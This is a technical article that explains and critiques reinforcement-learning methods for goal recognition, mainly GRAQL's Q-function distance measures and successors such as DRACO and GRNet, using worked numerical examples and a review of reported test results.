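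A high MaxUtil means a good fit, but the inference algorithm selects the smallest distance. The observer must therefore negate the sum, which gives distances of −190 and −138.5. Without the minus sign, the algorithm would choose the left end. The paper includes a minus sign in the formula for Divergence Point but not in the one for MaxUtil.

MaxUtil compares Q-values from different tables, so it works only if the tables use the same scale. If the reward for the left end were 200 instead of 100, the left end's total would double to about 277 and it would win. Amado and colleagues avoid this by using the same reward for all goals, but uneven training can have a similar effect. If the values for the left end are complete while those for the right end have reached 70 percent of their final level, the right end scores 133 and loses to the left end's 138.5, although the actor walked straight to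 the right end.

MaxUtil also favours nearby goals, because discounting makes every action worth less when the reward is far away. Suppose the corridor has nine cells instead of five, and the right-hand goal is on cell 9. The actor still starts on cell 3, two steps from the left-hand goal but now six steps from the right-hand one. After each step to the right, the totals are:

| Steps right | Goal on cell 9 | Goal on cell 1 |
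|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 124.7 | 138.5 |
| 3 | 197.6 | 197.6 |
| 4 | 278.6 | 250.7 |

The actor never takes a step towards cell 1, yet cell 1 leads after the first two steps and ties after the third. A robot that had to act early would go to the wrong end of the corridor. One remedy, used by the policy-based measures, is to compare each action with the alternatives in the same state, because the distance to the goal affects all of them.

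Every goal's total has the same number of terms, so the length of the record does not bias the choice between goals. It does make totals from records of different lengths hard to compare. A total of 190 is the highest possible for two steps in the corridor, but a poor one for ten steps. An observer therefore can't use a fixed total as the threshold for acting. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) presents a deep-learning successor to GRAQL that removes this dependence on length by averaging the distances over the steps.

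### Records with only states or only actions

If the record contains states but no actions, Amado and colleagues assume that the actor took the best action for the goal in each state:

MaxUtil(Q_g, Oˢ) = Σ max Q_g(sᵢ, a), with the maximum over all actions a.

For the states ⟨3, 4⟩, the right end still scores 90 + 100 = 190. The left end now scores 90 + 81 = 171, because the formula uses the value of stepping left from each cell. The gap shrinks from about 51 to 19. If the observer had seen only cell 3, both goals would score 90.

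The result can also depend on how the learner handles the goal state. Suppose the record also includes the actor's arrival on cell 5. If the learner receives its reward on arrival and the attempt ends there, no further reward is available, so the cell's value is 0 for the right end and 72.9 for the left. The totals are then 190 for the right end and 243.9 for the left, and the observer wrongly chooses the left end just as the actor reaches the right end. The pseudocode in the paper avoids this problem by attaching the reward to an action taken in the goal state. If the attempt ends with that action, cell 5 has a value of 100 for the right end, all other values fall by a tenth, and the totals are 271 for the right end and about 219.5 for the left.

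If the record contains actions but no states, the observer has to guess where each action took place. The formula considers all states in which the observed action would be the best one for the goal, and uses the state with the highest value:

MaxUtil(Q_g, Oᵃ) = Σ max Q_g(s, aᵢ), with the maximum over states s in which aᵢ is optimal for g.

If the goal is the right end, a step right is optimal on cells 1 to 4 and has its highest value on cell 4. Both observed steps therefore count as 100, although the actor cannot have stepped from cell 4 to cell 5 twice in a row. If the goal is the left end, a step right is not optimal on any cell outside the goal. The formula has no states to choose from, so a program needs a default value, such as 0.

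The guess works in the corridor because each action suits only one goal. On an open grid, a step right is the best action in many cells for almost any goal. If two goals can both be entered from the left, every step right counts as 100 for both, wherever the actor is. Amado and colleagues similarly explain this version's poor results in their grid domain, where every action is optimal in about half of the states.

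### Turning Q-values into a policy

KL-divergence and Divergence Point need to know how likely an actor with a given goal would be to take each action. Amado and colleagues divide the Q-value of an action by the sum of the Q-values of all actions in that state:

π_g(a | s) = Q_g(s, a) / Σ Q_g(s, a′), with the sum over all actions a′.

For an actor who wants the right end, the probability of a step right is about 0.55 from both cell 3, where it is 90 / (90 + 72.9), and cell 4, where it is 100 / (100 + 81). For an actor who wants the left end, it is about 0.45 from both cells. The probabilities do not depend on the distance to the goal, because a wrong step always adds two steps to the path, which makes its Q-value 0.9² = 0.81 times that of a correct step. In the nine-cell corridor, each step right still has a probability of about 0.55 for the far goal and 0.45 for the near one, so when the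 policies are compared, even the first step is evidence for the far goal.

The paper calls this a softmax policy, but it is a plain ratio. A softmax applies the exponential function first:

π_g(a | s) = exp(β · Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q_g(s, a′))

This is the Boltzmann distribution that Ramírez and Geffner used, with Q-values in place of costs. With β = 0.1, the softmax gives an actor whose goal is the right end a probability of 0.85 of stepping right from cell 3. With β = 1, the probability of a step left is less than one in ten million. The plain ratio, by contrast, describes an actor who goes the wrong way 45 percent of the time, and it has no β for the observer to adjust.

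An advantage of the plain ratio is that the size of the reward cancels out. If all Q-values for a goal double, or have all reached only 70 percent of their final level, the probabilities stay the same, whereas softmax probabilities would change.

Adding a constant to all the values does change the ratio, and this matters when Q-values are negative. Suppose the learner loses 1 point per step, with no other reward and no discounting. On cell 3, when the goal is the right end, a step right has a value of −2 and a step left has a value of −4. The ratio gives the better step a probability of only one third. To avoid this, Amado and colleagues add a constant that makes the values non-negative. The lowest value in the five-cell table is −5, so adding 5 turns −2 and −4 into 3 and 1, and the better step gets a probability of 0.75. But if the corridor had ten more cells on the left, the lowest value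 would be −15. The two values would then become 13 and 11, and the probability would fall to 0.54. Cells that the actor may never visit would therefore change the predicted behaviour near the goal.

### KL-divergence, as printed and as repaired

KL-divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Amado and colleagues, who call their version a modified KL-divergence, compare the policy for a goal with a "pseudo-policy", π_O, that represents the observations. It gives each observed action a probability of 1 in the state where it occurred, and it treats all actions as equally likely in states that do not appear in the record. The printed formula is

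KL(Q_g, O) = Σ π_g(aᵢ | sᵢ) · log [π_g(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_O(aᵢ | sᵢ)],

where the sum runs over the observed pairs only. The probability π_O is 1 for all of these pairs, so it has no effect. If p is the probability of an observed action under the policy for the goal, its term is simply p · log p.

With natural logarithms, each step right adds 0.55 × log 0.55, or about −0.33, to the total for the right end and 0.45 × log 0.45, or about −0.36, to the total for the left end. The totals are −0.66 and −0.72. The algorithm chooses the goal with the smaller total, so it wrongly chooses the left end.

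A true KL-divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are the same. By contrast, p · log p is 0 when p is 1 but negative for any p between 0 and 1, with its minimum at p ≈ 0.37. A goal that predicts the observed action with certainty therefore gets the worst possible score, and a goal that gives the action a probability of 0.37 gets the best.

The error disappears when all the probabilities are below 0.37, because p · log p then falls as p rises. Probabilities this low are common when the actor has many possible actions. If an observed action has a probability of 0.30 under one goal and 0.25 under another, the terms are −0.361 and −0.347, and the formula correctly ranks the first goal higher. A test in a domain with many actions might therefore not reveal the error.

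One way to repair the formula is to sum over all actions in the observed states, not just the observed actions. This requires a small smoothing constant, because the pseudo-policy gives the unobserved action a probability of 0, and dividing by 0 would make the distance infinite for both goals. If the observed action gets a probability of 0.99 and the other action 0.01, the distances are 2.76 for the right end and 3.72 for the left, so the observer chooses correctly.

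Another repair is to swap the two policies. Dann, Yao and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression* (2023), extend GRAQL to actors with several goals at once, and their paper shares an author with the original, Felipe Meneguzzi. They print the formula as

KL(O, Q_g) = Σ π_O(aᵢ | sᵢ) · log [π_O(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_g(aᵢ | sᵢ)].

Each term is now −log p, which is smallest when the goal makes the observed action most likely. Leaving out the unobserved actions does not change the result in this version, because each of their terms would be multiplied by a probability of 0.

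| Version | Right end | Left end | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed in the GRAQL paper | −0.66 | −0.72 | Left (wrong) |
| Sum over all actions, smoothing of 0.01 | 2.76 | 3.72 | Right |
| Policies swapped | 1.19 | 1.61 | Right |

The swapped version adds up −log p, which is the same as taking −log of the product of the probabilities, and that product is the likelihood of the observed actions. This likelihood is about 0.31 for the right end and 0.20 for the left. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives the right end a probability of 0.60. The observer thus gets a measure of confidence as well as a ranking, although the confidence depends on the plain ratio being a realistic model of the actor.

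These calculations test only the formula printed in the paper, which may contain a mistake that the program used for the paper's results does not. The only way to find out which formula the program used is to check its code. The research group's page, Automated Planning @PUCRS, lists a stable version of GRAQL among its public repositories as graql_aaai. Good test scores are not enough to identify the formula, because the printed version also ranks goals correctly when the actor has enough actions to choose from.

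The pseudo-policy has two further weaknesses. If the actor passes through a state twice and takes a different action each time, both actions get a probability of 1, so the probabilities in that state add up to 2. The rule for unobserved states also has no effect on the printed sum, which covers only observed states. If the sum included unobserved states, each goal's distance would depend partly on how strongly its policy favours certain actions in states the actor never visited.

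### Divergence Point: the first unlikely action

Divergence Point looks for the first moment at which the actor does something that an actor with the given goal would hardly ever do. Amado and colleagues adapted it from a measure by Macke and colleagues, which waits for an action with a probability of exactly 0. They replaced the 0 with a threshold, δ, because an action that suits one goal is rarely impossible under a similar one. The formula is

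DP(Q_g, O) = −min{t | π_g(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁) ≤ δ},

with δ = 0.1 in their tests. If the first unlikely action under one goal is the third, the distance is −3. If it is the eighth under another goal, the distance is −8, so the second goal is nearer.

In the corridor, the observed steps have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Neither is below 0.1, so Divergence Point never triggers and the two goals tie. The pseudocode replaces the current answer whenever a new distance is less than or equal to the smallest so far, so a tie goes to whichever goal comes last in the list. However, Amado and colleagues report that in the tests the method returned several goals when it could not distinguish between them.

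A longer corridor would not help, because a wrong step always has a probability of 0.45. Adding actions lowers the probabilities, but slowly. If the actor can undo any mistake with one step, a wrong action is worth at least 0.81 times as much as the best one. With four actions, its probability is therefore at least 0.81 / 3.81, or about 0.21, and it could fall to 0.1 only with nine or more actions.

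Divergence Point can still trigger when the agent makes a mistake that is hard or impossible to undo, such as falling into a pit. It can also trigger when unfinished training leaves a reasonable action with a Q-value near 0. In that case the measure partly reflects what the learner happened to try.

A real softmax would make Divergence Point more sensitive. With β = 1, an actor who wants the left end is extremely unlikely to take the first step right, so that goal gets a distance of −1. The right end never triggers the threshold, so the program chooses it if it treats this as a later divergence than any other. But with β = 0.1, the two steps have probabilities of about 0.15 and 0.18 for an actor who wants the left end, and the goals tie again.

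Even when it works, Divergence Point ignores everything after the first unlikely action. An actor who makes one serious mistake at the start and then walks straight to the goal gets the same score as one who never heads for that goal. MaxUtil and the swapped KL-divergence would take the later steps into account.

### Why gaps and detours do less damage

A stored plan describes one way to reach a goal, while a Q-function has a value for every action in every state. This difference matters even if the actor behaves perfectly. Suppose a goal on an open grid is one cell up and one cell to the right of the start. The stored plan is to go right and then up, but the actor goes up and then right. Both routes take two steps, but they share no state-action pair, so an observer who counts matches with the stored plan finds none. With a Q-function, the values of the two actions add up to 90 + 100 = 190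 on either route.

Amado and colleagues also tried starting the learning stage from a single stored optimal plan, giving a Q-value of 1 to each state-action pair on the plan and 0 to all others. With these initial values, MaxUtil only counts the observed pairs that match the plan. Further training then fills in the values of the alternatives. In their tests, Q-functions initialised this way did not differ significantly from those learned without a plan, so they reported results only for the simpler version.

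Missing observations remove evidence but otherwise cause little trouble, because the observer scores each remaining pair on its own. If the camera misses the actor's first step in the corridor, the record is ⟨4, right⟩, which the observer can score without working out how the actor got to cell 4. MaxUtil gives 100 for the right end and 65.61 for the left.

The same applies to detours. Suppose the actor first steps left to cell 2 and then walks right to cell 5. The stored plan for the right end contains no action for cell 2, so an observer who insists on an exact match would reject the goal. The Q-function for the right end gives the following values:

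| Observed step | Right end | Left end |
|---|---|---|
| Left from cell 3 | 72.9 | 90 |
| Right from cell 2 | 81 | 81 |
| Right from cell 3 | 90 | 72.9 |
| Right from cell 4 | 100 | 65.6 |
| Total | 343.9 | 309.5 |

The first step points to the wrong goal, but it lowers the right end's total only slightly, and the later steps outweigh it. The swapped KL-divergence also ends up favouring the right end, with an average distance per step of 0.65, compared with 0.75 for the left.

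Dann and colleagues further reduce the influence of old detours by replacing the sum with a moving average that gives more weight to recent actions. After each step, they multiply the previous average by η, a number between 0 and 1, and add (1 − η) times the new distance, with a correction for the starting value of 0. With η = 0.5, the distances in this example become 0.61 and 0.79, which widens the gap between the goals. They chose this method because their actors pursue several goals at once and the observer mainly needs to predict the next few actions. For an actor with a single fixed goal, the moving average would discard useful evidence from early in the record.

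Exact matching with a single plan is a weak baseline. GRAQL and Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method both tolerate detours, but the 2010 method needs new plans, while GRAQL uses values it has already stored.

That tolerance depends on what the learner explored. If it never found a way to the goal from a state, all the Q-values there may still be 0. A detour through that state then adds nothing to MaxUtil for that goal but may add a lot for a goal whose Q-function was better trained. The policy formula divides 0 by 0 in such a state, so a program needs a fallback rule, such as treating all actions as equally likely.

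## How accurate are Q-function distances in tests?

Amado and colleagues tested GRAQL against Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 planning method in three small domains, in which the actor builds towers of blocks (Blocks), solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle (Hanoi) or walks across a grid. Each domain had ten problems with four candidate goals, which the researchers chose to be similar.

Each problem had seven variants, which makes 210 tests. In five variants, the observer saw 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 percent of the steps of an optimal plan, with any missing steps removed at random. In the other two, the observer saw half or all of the steps of a plan that contained a four-step detour.

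Raising the number of training attempts per goal from 500 to 10,000 or 30,000 changed the length of the learner's plans by only about 5 percent, sometimes for the worse. Often the most important factor was whether the learner reached the goal at least once.

The table gives the accuracy of the three GRAQL measures and the planner. The detour rows are averages over the two variants.

| Test | MaxUtil | KL-divergence | Divergence Point | Planner |
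|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, 10% of steps | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Hanoi, 10% of steps | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Grid, 10% of steps | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Blocks, all steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Hanoi, all steps | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Grid, all steps | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Blocks, detour | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Hanoi, detour | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
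| Grid, detour | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

KL-divergence was perfectly accurate when the observer saw every step. MaxUtil was most accurate when the agent took detours in Blocks and Hanoi, but in the grid the planner was more accurate than all three GRAQL measures.

### What "accuracy" counts

Ramírez and Geffner counted a problem as solved if the true goal was among those ranked first. Amado and colleagues instead treat each candidate goal as a separate yes-or-no decision, and count the share of decisions that are right. An observer therefore gets credit for every wrong goal it rejects. With four candidates, the possible scores include:

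| Observer's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The true goal only | 1.00 |
| The true goal and one wrong goal | 0.75 |
| One wrong goal only | 0.50 |
| All four goals | 0.25 |

An observer who names a single goal scores at least 0.50, and one who picks a goal at random averages 0.625. An observer who returns all four goals because the evidence fits them equally well scores lower than one who names a single wrong goal.

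This explains much of the planner's score of 0.44 in Blocks. Amado and colleagues also report recall, the share of problems in which the true goal is among the answers, and precision, the share of the answers that are true goals. The planner's recall was 0.90 and its precision 0.25, so over ten problems it returned the true goal nine times, along with 27 wrong goals. KL-divergence returned the true goal eight times, along with two wrong goals. By Ramírez and Geffner's measure, the planner would have scored 0.90, the same as MaxUtil and better than KL-divergence.

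Whether ties should be penalised this way depends on what the observer has to do next. A robot that must fetch something now needs a single answer, but if it can wait, it is better off knowing that the evidence is ambiguous.

The planner's published accuracy scores also don't match the four candidate goals in each problem. In Blocks, the planner returned 27 wrong goals and missed one correct goal. With four candidates in each of ten problems, those 28 errors would give an accuracy of 0.30. The published score is 0.44, which fits five candidates per problem, as do the planner's scores in the other domains. Either the planner considered an extra goal or the calculation used the wrong total, so the planner's accuracy is not strictly comparable with GRAQL's.

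The two methods also received different information, since the planner used only actions and GRAQL used states as well in its main tests. Plans in Blocks averaged eight steps, so observing 10 percent of a plan means seeing about one step. But a single recorded state shows where every block is, and if it comes from late in the plan, the tower may be almost finished.

In a separate test, MaxUtil received only the actions. It still beat the planner in Blocks and Hanoi on every measure except recall, so the extra information doesn't explain the whole difference. But in the grid, its accuracy fell to 0.54 and its precision to 0.23, both below the average for a random pick.

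### How much ten problems can establish

Each cell for a single variant covers only ten problems. At the 95 percent confidence level, ten right answers out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69 percent, and eight out of ten with anything from 44 to 97 percent. Small differences in the table therefore mean little. In the grid, for example, MaxUtil found the true goal in six problems with 10 percent of the steps, eight with 30 percent and six with 50 percent.

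The variants reuse the same 30 problems, so averaging over them helps less than the total of 210 suggests. Apart from the inserted detours, the observations came from a planner's optimal plans. The results are good evidence that GRAQL can recognise efficient behaviour in small domains from incomplete records, but little evidence of how it would do with people.

GRAQL scored lower when Wen and Amado (2025), in *Goal Recognition via Variational Causality*, reran it in the same three domains with the same design of 210 problems. In Blocks, the average accuracy was 0.84 for MaxUtil and 0.83 for KL-divergence, compared with 0.98 and 0.97 in the original test. Recall was still at least 0.96, so the lower accuracy came mostly from ties.

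Wen and Amado's replication was inexact because they changed the learning stage to prioritise the states and actions in the observation sequence. The modified version therefore needs the observations before learning starts, whereas the original GRAQL learns before the actor moves. Wen and Amado's own method, which adds estimates of cause and effect to the Q-tables, averaged 0.91 in Blocks. Some of its results are inconsistent. With all steps observed in Blocks, they report perfect precision and recall but an accuracy of 0.93, although perfect precision and recall imply an accuracy of 1.

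### A robot in continuous space

*Real-Time Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaced GRAQL's tables with neural networks, which can handle continuous positions and speeds. Zihao Fang and colleagues trained a simulated wheeled robot to drive to random points on a map, giving the network the goal's position as an input. The observer then used MaxUtil to infer which of five destinations the robot was heading for, and they repeated each test 100 times.

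The tests covered two kinds of missing observations. In one, the robot's position arrived less often but at regular intervals. In the other, a sensor failed for a continuous period. With 5 percent of the observations and no moving obstacles, recall was 0.86 in the first case and 0.60 in the second. Long gaps are evidently harder than evenly spaced ones, so tests that delete random steps may overestimate accuracy when a sensor fails.

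Fang and colleagues also corrupted the observations, which the GRAQL tests did not do. With all observations and a signal ten times as powerful as the noise, recall was between 0.80 and 0.90 for three types of noise when there were no moving obstacles. With half of the observations and Poisson noise, recall fell to 0.00. The observer chose the wrong destination every time, but its accuracy was still 0.60 because it correctly rejected three of the four wrong destinations in each test. The researchers describe accuracy as consistently above 60 percent, but with five candidates that is hardly better than the score for choosing wrongly every time.

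They tested no other recognition method, so the results don't show whether Q-functions were better than the alternatives.

### Learning from solved examples

GRNet, the system in *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, 2022), instead learns from recorded plans whose goals are known. Its neural network takes the names of the observed actions as input and gives each possible fact a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be part of the goal. The score of a candidate goal is the sum of the scores of its facts.

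In their example, the actor picks up block C, stacks it on B and picks up F. One candidate goal is to have C on B and F on C. If the network gives these facts scores of 1.000 and 0.017, the goal's score is the sum of these, 1.017. The other candidate, G on H and H on F, scores 0.003. Summing may favour goals with many facts, because adding a fact to a goal can never lower its score.

GRAQL needs a Q-function for every goal, but GRNet needs only one network for a whole domain. That network can handle any candidate goals made up of facts it saw in training. Chiari and colleagues trained GRNet on 55,000 examples in each of six planning domains and compared it with a landmark-based recogniser. They measured accuracy more simply, as the percentage of problems solved, and counted the landmark method as correct even when it tied the true goal with others.

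| Share of actions observed | GRNet, range over six domains | Landmark method, range over six domains |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53–77% | 39–69% |
| 50% | 69–90% | 53–83% |
| 70% | 83–96% | 76–90% |

GRNet was more accurate in every domain at every level. These percentages are not comparable with GRAQL's scores, which look better. Each problem had 6 to 21 candidate goals, so a random guess would be right only 5 to 17 percent of the time, and wrong answers earned no credit. The test was also much larger, with about 6,000 problems in most domains.

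The main drawback is the amount of training data required. In one domain, accuracy fell below 40 percent when the researchers used only a fifth of the training examples. They generated the examples with a planner, which requires a domain model. Chiari and colleagues did not compare GRNet with GRAQL, so we can't tell from their results which is more accurate.

### Replacing Q-tables with policies

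Nageris and colleagues' DRACO, the 2025 successor to GRAQL, trains two neural networks for each goal: an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how good each state is. With complete observations of states and actions, the observer uses only the actor, because its policy can be compared directly with what the observed agent did.

DRACO has two main distance measures. The first, which the paper calls the Wasserstein distance, is the average difference between each observed action aᵢ and an action ãᵢ drawn at random from the policy for the same state:

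Δ_W = (1/n) · Σ |aᵢ − ãᵢ|

The second is the average Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the observed action and the policy's mean action:

Δ_Z = (1/n) · Σ |aᵢ − μᵢ| / σᵢ

Suppose a robot arm moves 0.5 units. The policy for goal A predicts 0.4 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the policy for goal B predicts 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The Z-score is 1 for both goals. The Wasserstein distance averages about 0.12 for A and 0.35 for B, so it correctly favours A, the more accurate prediction. If both predictions are normal distributions, the observed move is three times as likely under A. The Z-score does not reflect this difference because it does not penalise imprecise predictions.

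The Z-score did slightly worse than the Wasserstein distance when the policies had trained for fewer than 125,000 attempts, and slightly better after 150,000. Nageris and colleagues suggest that this may be because the standard deviations take longer to stabilise. The Wasserstein distance also did better with noisy observations and when the observer saw less than half of the steps.

The tests of DRACO used small grids and a simulated robot arm that reaches for one of two to four spheres. The observations came from agents trained with a different learning algorithm, not from a planner. In the grids, DRACO, GRAQL and the planner all made perfect predictions when they received at least half of the steps. The table shows F-scores for some of the harder cases. The F-score combines precision and recall and is 1 when both are perfect.

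| Grid and share of steps observed | DRACO | GRAQL | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals, 10% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Three goals with lava, 10% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Three goals, 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Three goals with lava, 30% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Nageris and colleagues write that DRACO dominates the other methods when few steps are visible, but the planner did better in the grid with lava. However, DRACO worked from images, which are a harder input than the coordinates GRAQL received or the complete model given to the planner.

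They also count DRACO's greater confidence in its favour. On average, the gap between its two most probable goals was 71 percent of the higher probability, compared with about 10 percent for the other methods. But confidence is useful only if it matches the success rate. In the lava grid, with 10 percent of the steps observed, the average gap was 81 percent. With three candidate goals, the most probable one therefore had an average probability of at least 72 percent, yet it was the true goal in only six of ten problems. Ten problems are too few to prove overconfidence, but a robot should not rely on these probabilities without further tests.

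With the robot arm, DRACO clearly outperformed GRAQL, which had to divide the continuous space into small cells. GRAQL's score barely improved even when it was given every step. The problem probably arose during learning, because a table can't generalise from one cell to its neighbours as a neural network can.

### Later tests of DRACO and GRAQL

Shamir and colleagues include DRACO in their software library and report the share of problems it solved in four continuous environments. Given the first 30 percent of the steps, it solved 90 percent of the robot-arm problems and all of the parking problems, but only 56 and 57 percent of the problems in the two mazes. Given all the steps, it solved 87 percent in each maze.

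Another test compared records that stop early with records that have random gaps. DRACO solved 86 percent of the robot arm problems when given the first half of the movement, and all of them when given a random half of the steps. A random sample usually includes steps close to the goal, which an observer who has to act early would not have seen. The GRAQL tests used random samples, so they probably overstate how well GRAQL would recognise goals early.

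A newer paper, *GRAIL* (2026), tests GRAQL in a 9-by-9 grid. The table gives the average F-scores over ten runs. In the last two columns, the actor makes unnecessary turns before each action but otherwise follows the best path.

| Candidate goals | Optimal, 10% observed | Optimal, 30% observed | Extra turns, 10% observed | Extra turns, 30% observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
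| 4 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

GRAQL's score falls as the number of goals grows, and falls further when the actor wastes time. The estimates are quite uncertain. For six goals and 10 percent of an optimal path, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 0.63. But the trend is consistent, and it suggests that the high scores of 2022 depended partly on having only four candidate goals and mostly efficient actors. GRAIL's policies, which are learned from demonstrations, did better than GRAQL in most of the tests with extra turns.

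### Computing costs

Nageris and colleagues measured how much time Q-functions and learned policies save during recognition and what they cost beforehand:

| Method | Average training time | Average recognition time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | None | 2 seconds | Not reported |
| GRAQL | 1,108 minutes | 0.1 seconds | 3,190 MB |
| DRACO | 13.5 minutes | 0.12 seconds | 8 MB |

GRAQL also took an average of 3.4 minutes to load each Q-table, and an observer would have to load them in advance. Its training time depends heavily on the environment. In GRAIL's small grid, training took about 300 seconds per goal on a laptop. The hardware also differed in the comparison above, where DRACO trained on a graphics processor and GRAQL did not.

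Both learned methods save about 1.9 seconds each time the observer makes a prediction. At that rate, DRACO would make up for its training time after about 430 predictions, and GRAQL after about 35,000. These figures are rough because the averages come from different environments. An observer who updates the prediction after every step of a ten-step plan would make 430 predictions over 43 plans.

For a few predictions, then, the planner uses less computing time overall. But the delay at each step can matter more than the total. A kitchen robot can train overnight, but a two-second delay at every step may make its help useless. The advantage of training beforehand shrinks if the candidate goals change often, since each new goal requires more training. *GRAML* (2025) likewise attributes longer running times to methods that learn a full policy for each new goal.

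GRNet also requires training in advance in exchange for faster recognition. After training on 55,000 solved examples, it took an average of 0.06 seconds per problem, compared with 1.16 seconds for the landmark method.

These timings exclude the human work of preparing the environment. Someone has to write a domain model for the planner. GRAQL and DRACO don't need one, but Amado and colleagues point out in their 2024 survey that recognisers based on reinforcement learning assume a simulator that can supply unlimited data. Such a simulator is easy to write for a grid, but building one for a kitchen with a person in it could take far more work than describing the available actions for a planner.

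## What must the observer know about the environment and the actor?

Whoever writes a domain model or builds a simulator has to decide what to leave out. Masters and Vered examined model-based goal recognition, which relies on a domain model, and identified 20 assumptions that researchers often make, sometimes without stating them. For most of these they name a default, the version that seems to hold when researchers do not specify one. The main defaults are:

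| Subject | Default | Harder alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Discrete, with a finite number of states | Continuous |
| Change | Only the actor changes anything | The environment also changes by itself |
| Results of actions | Certain | Uncertain |
| Agents present | One actor | Several agents |
| Domain model | Known | Partly known or unknown |
| Goal | One, which stays the same | Several, or one that changes |
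| Attitude to the observer | Unaware or indifferent | Cooperative or deceptive |
| Actor's behaviour | Sensitive to cost, if not always optimal | Erratic or deliberately costly |
| Actor's knowledge and costs | The same as the observer's | Different |

A family kitchen can violate every one of these defaults in a single evening.

Masters and Vered also tabulated which published methods handle each of 17 of the harder properties. Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method handles almost none of them, and its successors each add a few, including suboptimal behaviour in 2010, uncertain results in 2011, and false observations and continuous space in 2016. The first method in this line to consider a changing environment dates from 2020. Masters and Vered conclude that new approaches tend to start close to the defaults and that later work relaxes the assumptions one by one. A limitation is also more likely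 to get attention once somebody has stated it openly.

Two of the methods in the table consider changing environments, and only the work of Baker and colleagues explicitly handles changing goals. No method does both, so none covers a cook who changes the menu while other things in the kitchen are also changing. In unclear cases, Masters and Vered accepted what the researchers had declared, so a tick in the table does not prove that a method was tested successfully.

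Representing the environment as a discrete grid can lose evidence about the actor's goal. *Plan Recognition in Continuous Domains* (Kaminka, Vered and Agmon, 2018) shows that for any cell size there is a problem in which the exact path distinguishes two goals but the sequence of cells does not. A fine enough grid would work for any one problem, so the grid should not be fixed before the problem is known. The 2010 formula does not carry over to continuous space because it needs the lowest-cost plan that does not contain the observations, and a path that misses an observed point by a millimetre meets that condition at almost no extra cost. Kaminka and colleagues instead divide the cost of the best plan for a goal by the cost of a plan that fits the observations.

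The catalogue is incomplete, as its authors acknowledge. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) adds to it the assumption that the observer cannot move to get a better view, and attributes this assumption to all earlier work. The attribution is too broad, because Masters and Vered's table includes a 2020 method in which the observer can intervene in the actor's environment.

### A blocked passage

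Planner methods need the transition function in writing, as a list of what each action requires and changes. GRAQL does not, because its learner samples the results of actions from the environment or a simulator. But the transition function still determines the values that it learns. For an actor who always takes the best next action,

Q_g(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r_g + γ · max Q_g(s′, a′)],

where the sum is over the possible next states s′, r_g is the reward for goal g and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The stored value combines the probabilities and the rewards in one number. If the probabilities change, nobody can correct them separately.

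Suppose eight floor tiles, numbered 1 to 8 clockwise, surround a kitchen island. The cook starts on tile 1. The fridge is on tile 3, two steps clockwise, and the stove is on tile 7, two steps anticlockwise. The reward and discount factor are the same as in the corridor. If the cook takes two steps clockwise, MaxUtil is 190 for the fridge and about 138.5 for the stove, so the observer correctly chooses the fridge.

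Suppose the open dishwasher door covers tile 2. The same cook wants the fridge again, but must now go the long way round and starts with two steps anticlockwise. The old Q-functions give 138.5 for the fridge and 190 for the stove, so the observer chooses the stove. Although the cook has behaved perfectly and the record is complete, the observer is wrong because the Q-functions still describe the floor with tile 2 clear.

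The table shows the likelihood of the observed steps, using the plain ratio of Q-values as the policy.

| Observed steps | Q-functions | Fridge | Stove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clockwise, floor clear | Learned on the clear floor | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Two anticlockwise, tile 2 blocked | Learned on the clear floor | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Two anticlockwise, tile 2 blocked | Learned again with tile 2 blocked | 0.29 | 0.29 |

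With the new Q-functions, the two goals correctly tie, because both routes now start the same way. The robot should therefore wait until the cook stops at the stove or walks past it.

A planner with an outdated map would make the same mistake. It would calculate that the cook had chosen a six-step route to the fridge instead of a two-step one. Somebody has to notice the open door before either method can be corrected. They can then delete tile 2 from the planner's map, and the next call to the planner will take this into account, but GRAQL has to relearn the Q-function of every goal whose values depended on that tile.

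### Incomplete and learned models

*Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018) lets the modeller mark some preconditions and effects as merely possible. For example, the modeller may not know whether the toaster works only when a wall switch is on. The recogniser then extracts possible landmarks as well as definite ones. The researchers made test problems by removing information from complete models, and they report fast and accurate recognition at most levels of incompleteness. This approach helps when the modeller knows which parts of the model are uncertain, but it would not help with the dishwasher, since nobody had marked tile 2 as doubtful.

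Other researchers learn the model from data. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) describes several such attempts. Amado and colleagues learned models from images in 2018. Pereira and colleagues used approximate transition functions for continuous control in 2019 and studied how errors in these functions affect recognition. Polyvyanyy and colleagues extracted models from event logs in 2020.

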